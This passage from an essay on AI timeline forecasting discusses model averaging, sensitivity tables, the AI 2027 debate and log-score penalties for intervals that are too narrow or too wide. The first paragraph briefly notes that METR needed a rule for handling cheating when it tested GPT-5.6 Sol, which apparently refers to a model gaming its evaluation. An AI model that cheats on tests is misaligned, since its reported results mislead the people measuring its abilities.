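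Forecasters can also fix the time window, the curve and the threshold in advance, so that they can't choose the combination that gives the most striking result. For AI, much of the data is already public, so doing so mainly protects future updates. A fixed rule may also become unsuitable, for example after a structural break. METR already had a standard rule for handling cheating when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which prevented it from picking a convenient number afterwards but did not make the number reliable.

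Uncertainty about the shape of the trend calls for averaging over several curves. The forecaster gives each curve a prior probability, multiplies it by the probability that the curve gives to the observed data, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. These become the weights, w, in

P(outcome) = w₁P₁(outcome) + w₂P₂(outcome) + …

The variance of a forecast that combines several curves is the weighted average of the curves' variances plus the weighted variance of their central forecasts. With equal weights on Moss's three rising curves, the standard deviation of the date for a 125-year time horizon is about 17 months, compared with 7 months for the straight line alone.

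When the curves fit about equally well, though, the data barely change the prior probabilities, so the result depends on the forecaster's judgement. Draper explains why the data cannot replace that judgement. Ten yes-or-no observations have 1,024 possible sequences, and a complete model must assign each a probability. Ten observations are far too few to choose among all such models, so the forecaster has to rule out almost all of them in advance. If the forecaster states the priors, readers can at least substitute their own.

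Giving every input a distribution, as Epoch AI's Direct Approach does for its main inputs, combines the errors in growth rates and thresholds. But people often have to choose these distributions by judgement, and Chatfield reports that intervals based on judgement are generally too narrow. If independent inputs are added together and each one's standard deviation is a third too small, the sum's standard deviation is also a third too small. Widening the distributions also helps little if the central value is badly wrong, as it was for algorithmic progress in Biological Anchors.

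A sensitivity table, like the one for Claude Opus 4.6, shows how the date changes under different assumptions without requiring the forecaster to assign probabilities. It is therefore the easiest remedy to apply, and a good way to find out which assumption needs more research. But the table doesn't show how likely each row is, and five assumptions with three possible values each already give 243 dates. Most forecasters therefore change one assumption at a time, which misses cases where two errors reinforce each other.

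### What an uncertain forecast is worth

Forecasters disagree about whether a very uncertain forecast is worth publishing. In the sharpest exchange, over *AI 2027*, Titotal thought that even the forecast's wide ranges severely underestimated the uncertainty, and that precise yearly forecasts would make people more overconfident. He recommended plans that would work under many courses of AI development rather than ones that depend on a forecast.

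Other critics were more concerned about the appearance of rigour. The forecasters behind *AI 2027* had set many of the model's parameters by judgement, but the large amount of supporting research could give readers the impression that the dates followed from the data. One reader argued that if a result is very sensitive to parameters chosen by intuition, the forecaster might as well draw the graph by hand. Eli Lifland also apologised for a graph that compared new AI models with a simplified curve instead of the full model's output.

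Lifland agreed that the number of adjustable parameters was a reason to distrust the forecast, but he did not think simple extrapolation alone could predict advanced AI. He and Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the *AI 2027* forecasters, considered their model the best available and invited others to improve on it. A critic answered that being the best available does not make a forecast good enough to rely on. Kokotajlo moved his expected date back to 2028 because of the modelling, so it had some use beyond defending what he already believed.

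Supporters also pointed out that if the date is very uncertain, it could be early. Someone who thinks AI is unpredictable should not plan as if superhuman programmers in 2027 were impossible, and failing to prepare for them could do serious harm.

A calculation supports this argument. Suppose an event is expected in 14 years and the error in that date is normally distributed. With a standard deviation of 4 years, the chance that the event happens within the next 4 years is 0.6%. With a standard deviation of 8 years, it is 11%. The wider forecast could justify precautions that the narrower one would not. But it lowers the chance that the event happens within two years of the central date from 38% to 20%, so it gives less support to plans built around that date. And a forecaster can widen the distribution without a detailed model, so this argument does not resolve the complaint about false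 authority.

An interval can also be too wide, but the penalty for this is usually smaller. One common way to score a forecast is by the logarithm of the probability density it gave to the actual outcome. If errors are normal with a standard deviation of σ, and the forecaster has the right central value but states a standard deviation of s, the average loss compared with stating σ is

ln(s/σ) + σ²/(2s²) − 1/2

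If forecast errors are normally distributed, stating half the correct standard deviation lowers the expected log score (natural log) by 0.81, while stating twice the correct one lowers it by 0.32. The score falls by 6.1 if the stated standard deviation is a quarter of the correct one, and by 0.92 if it is four times as large. A forecaster who is unsure how wide to make an interval should therefore lean towards the wider one.
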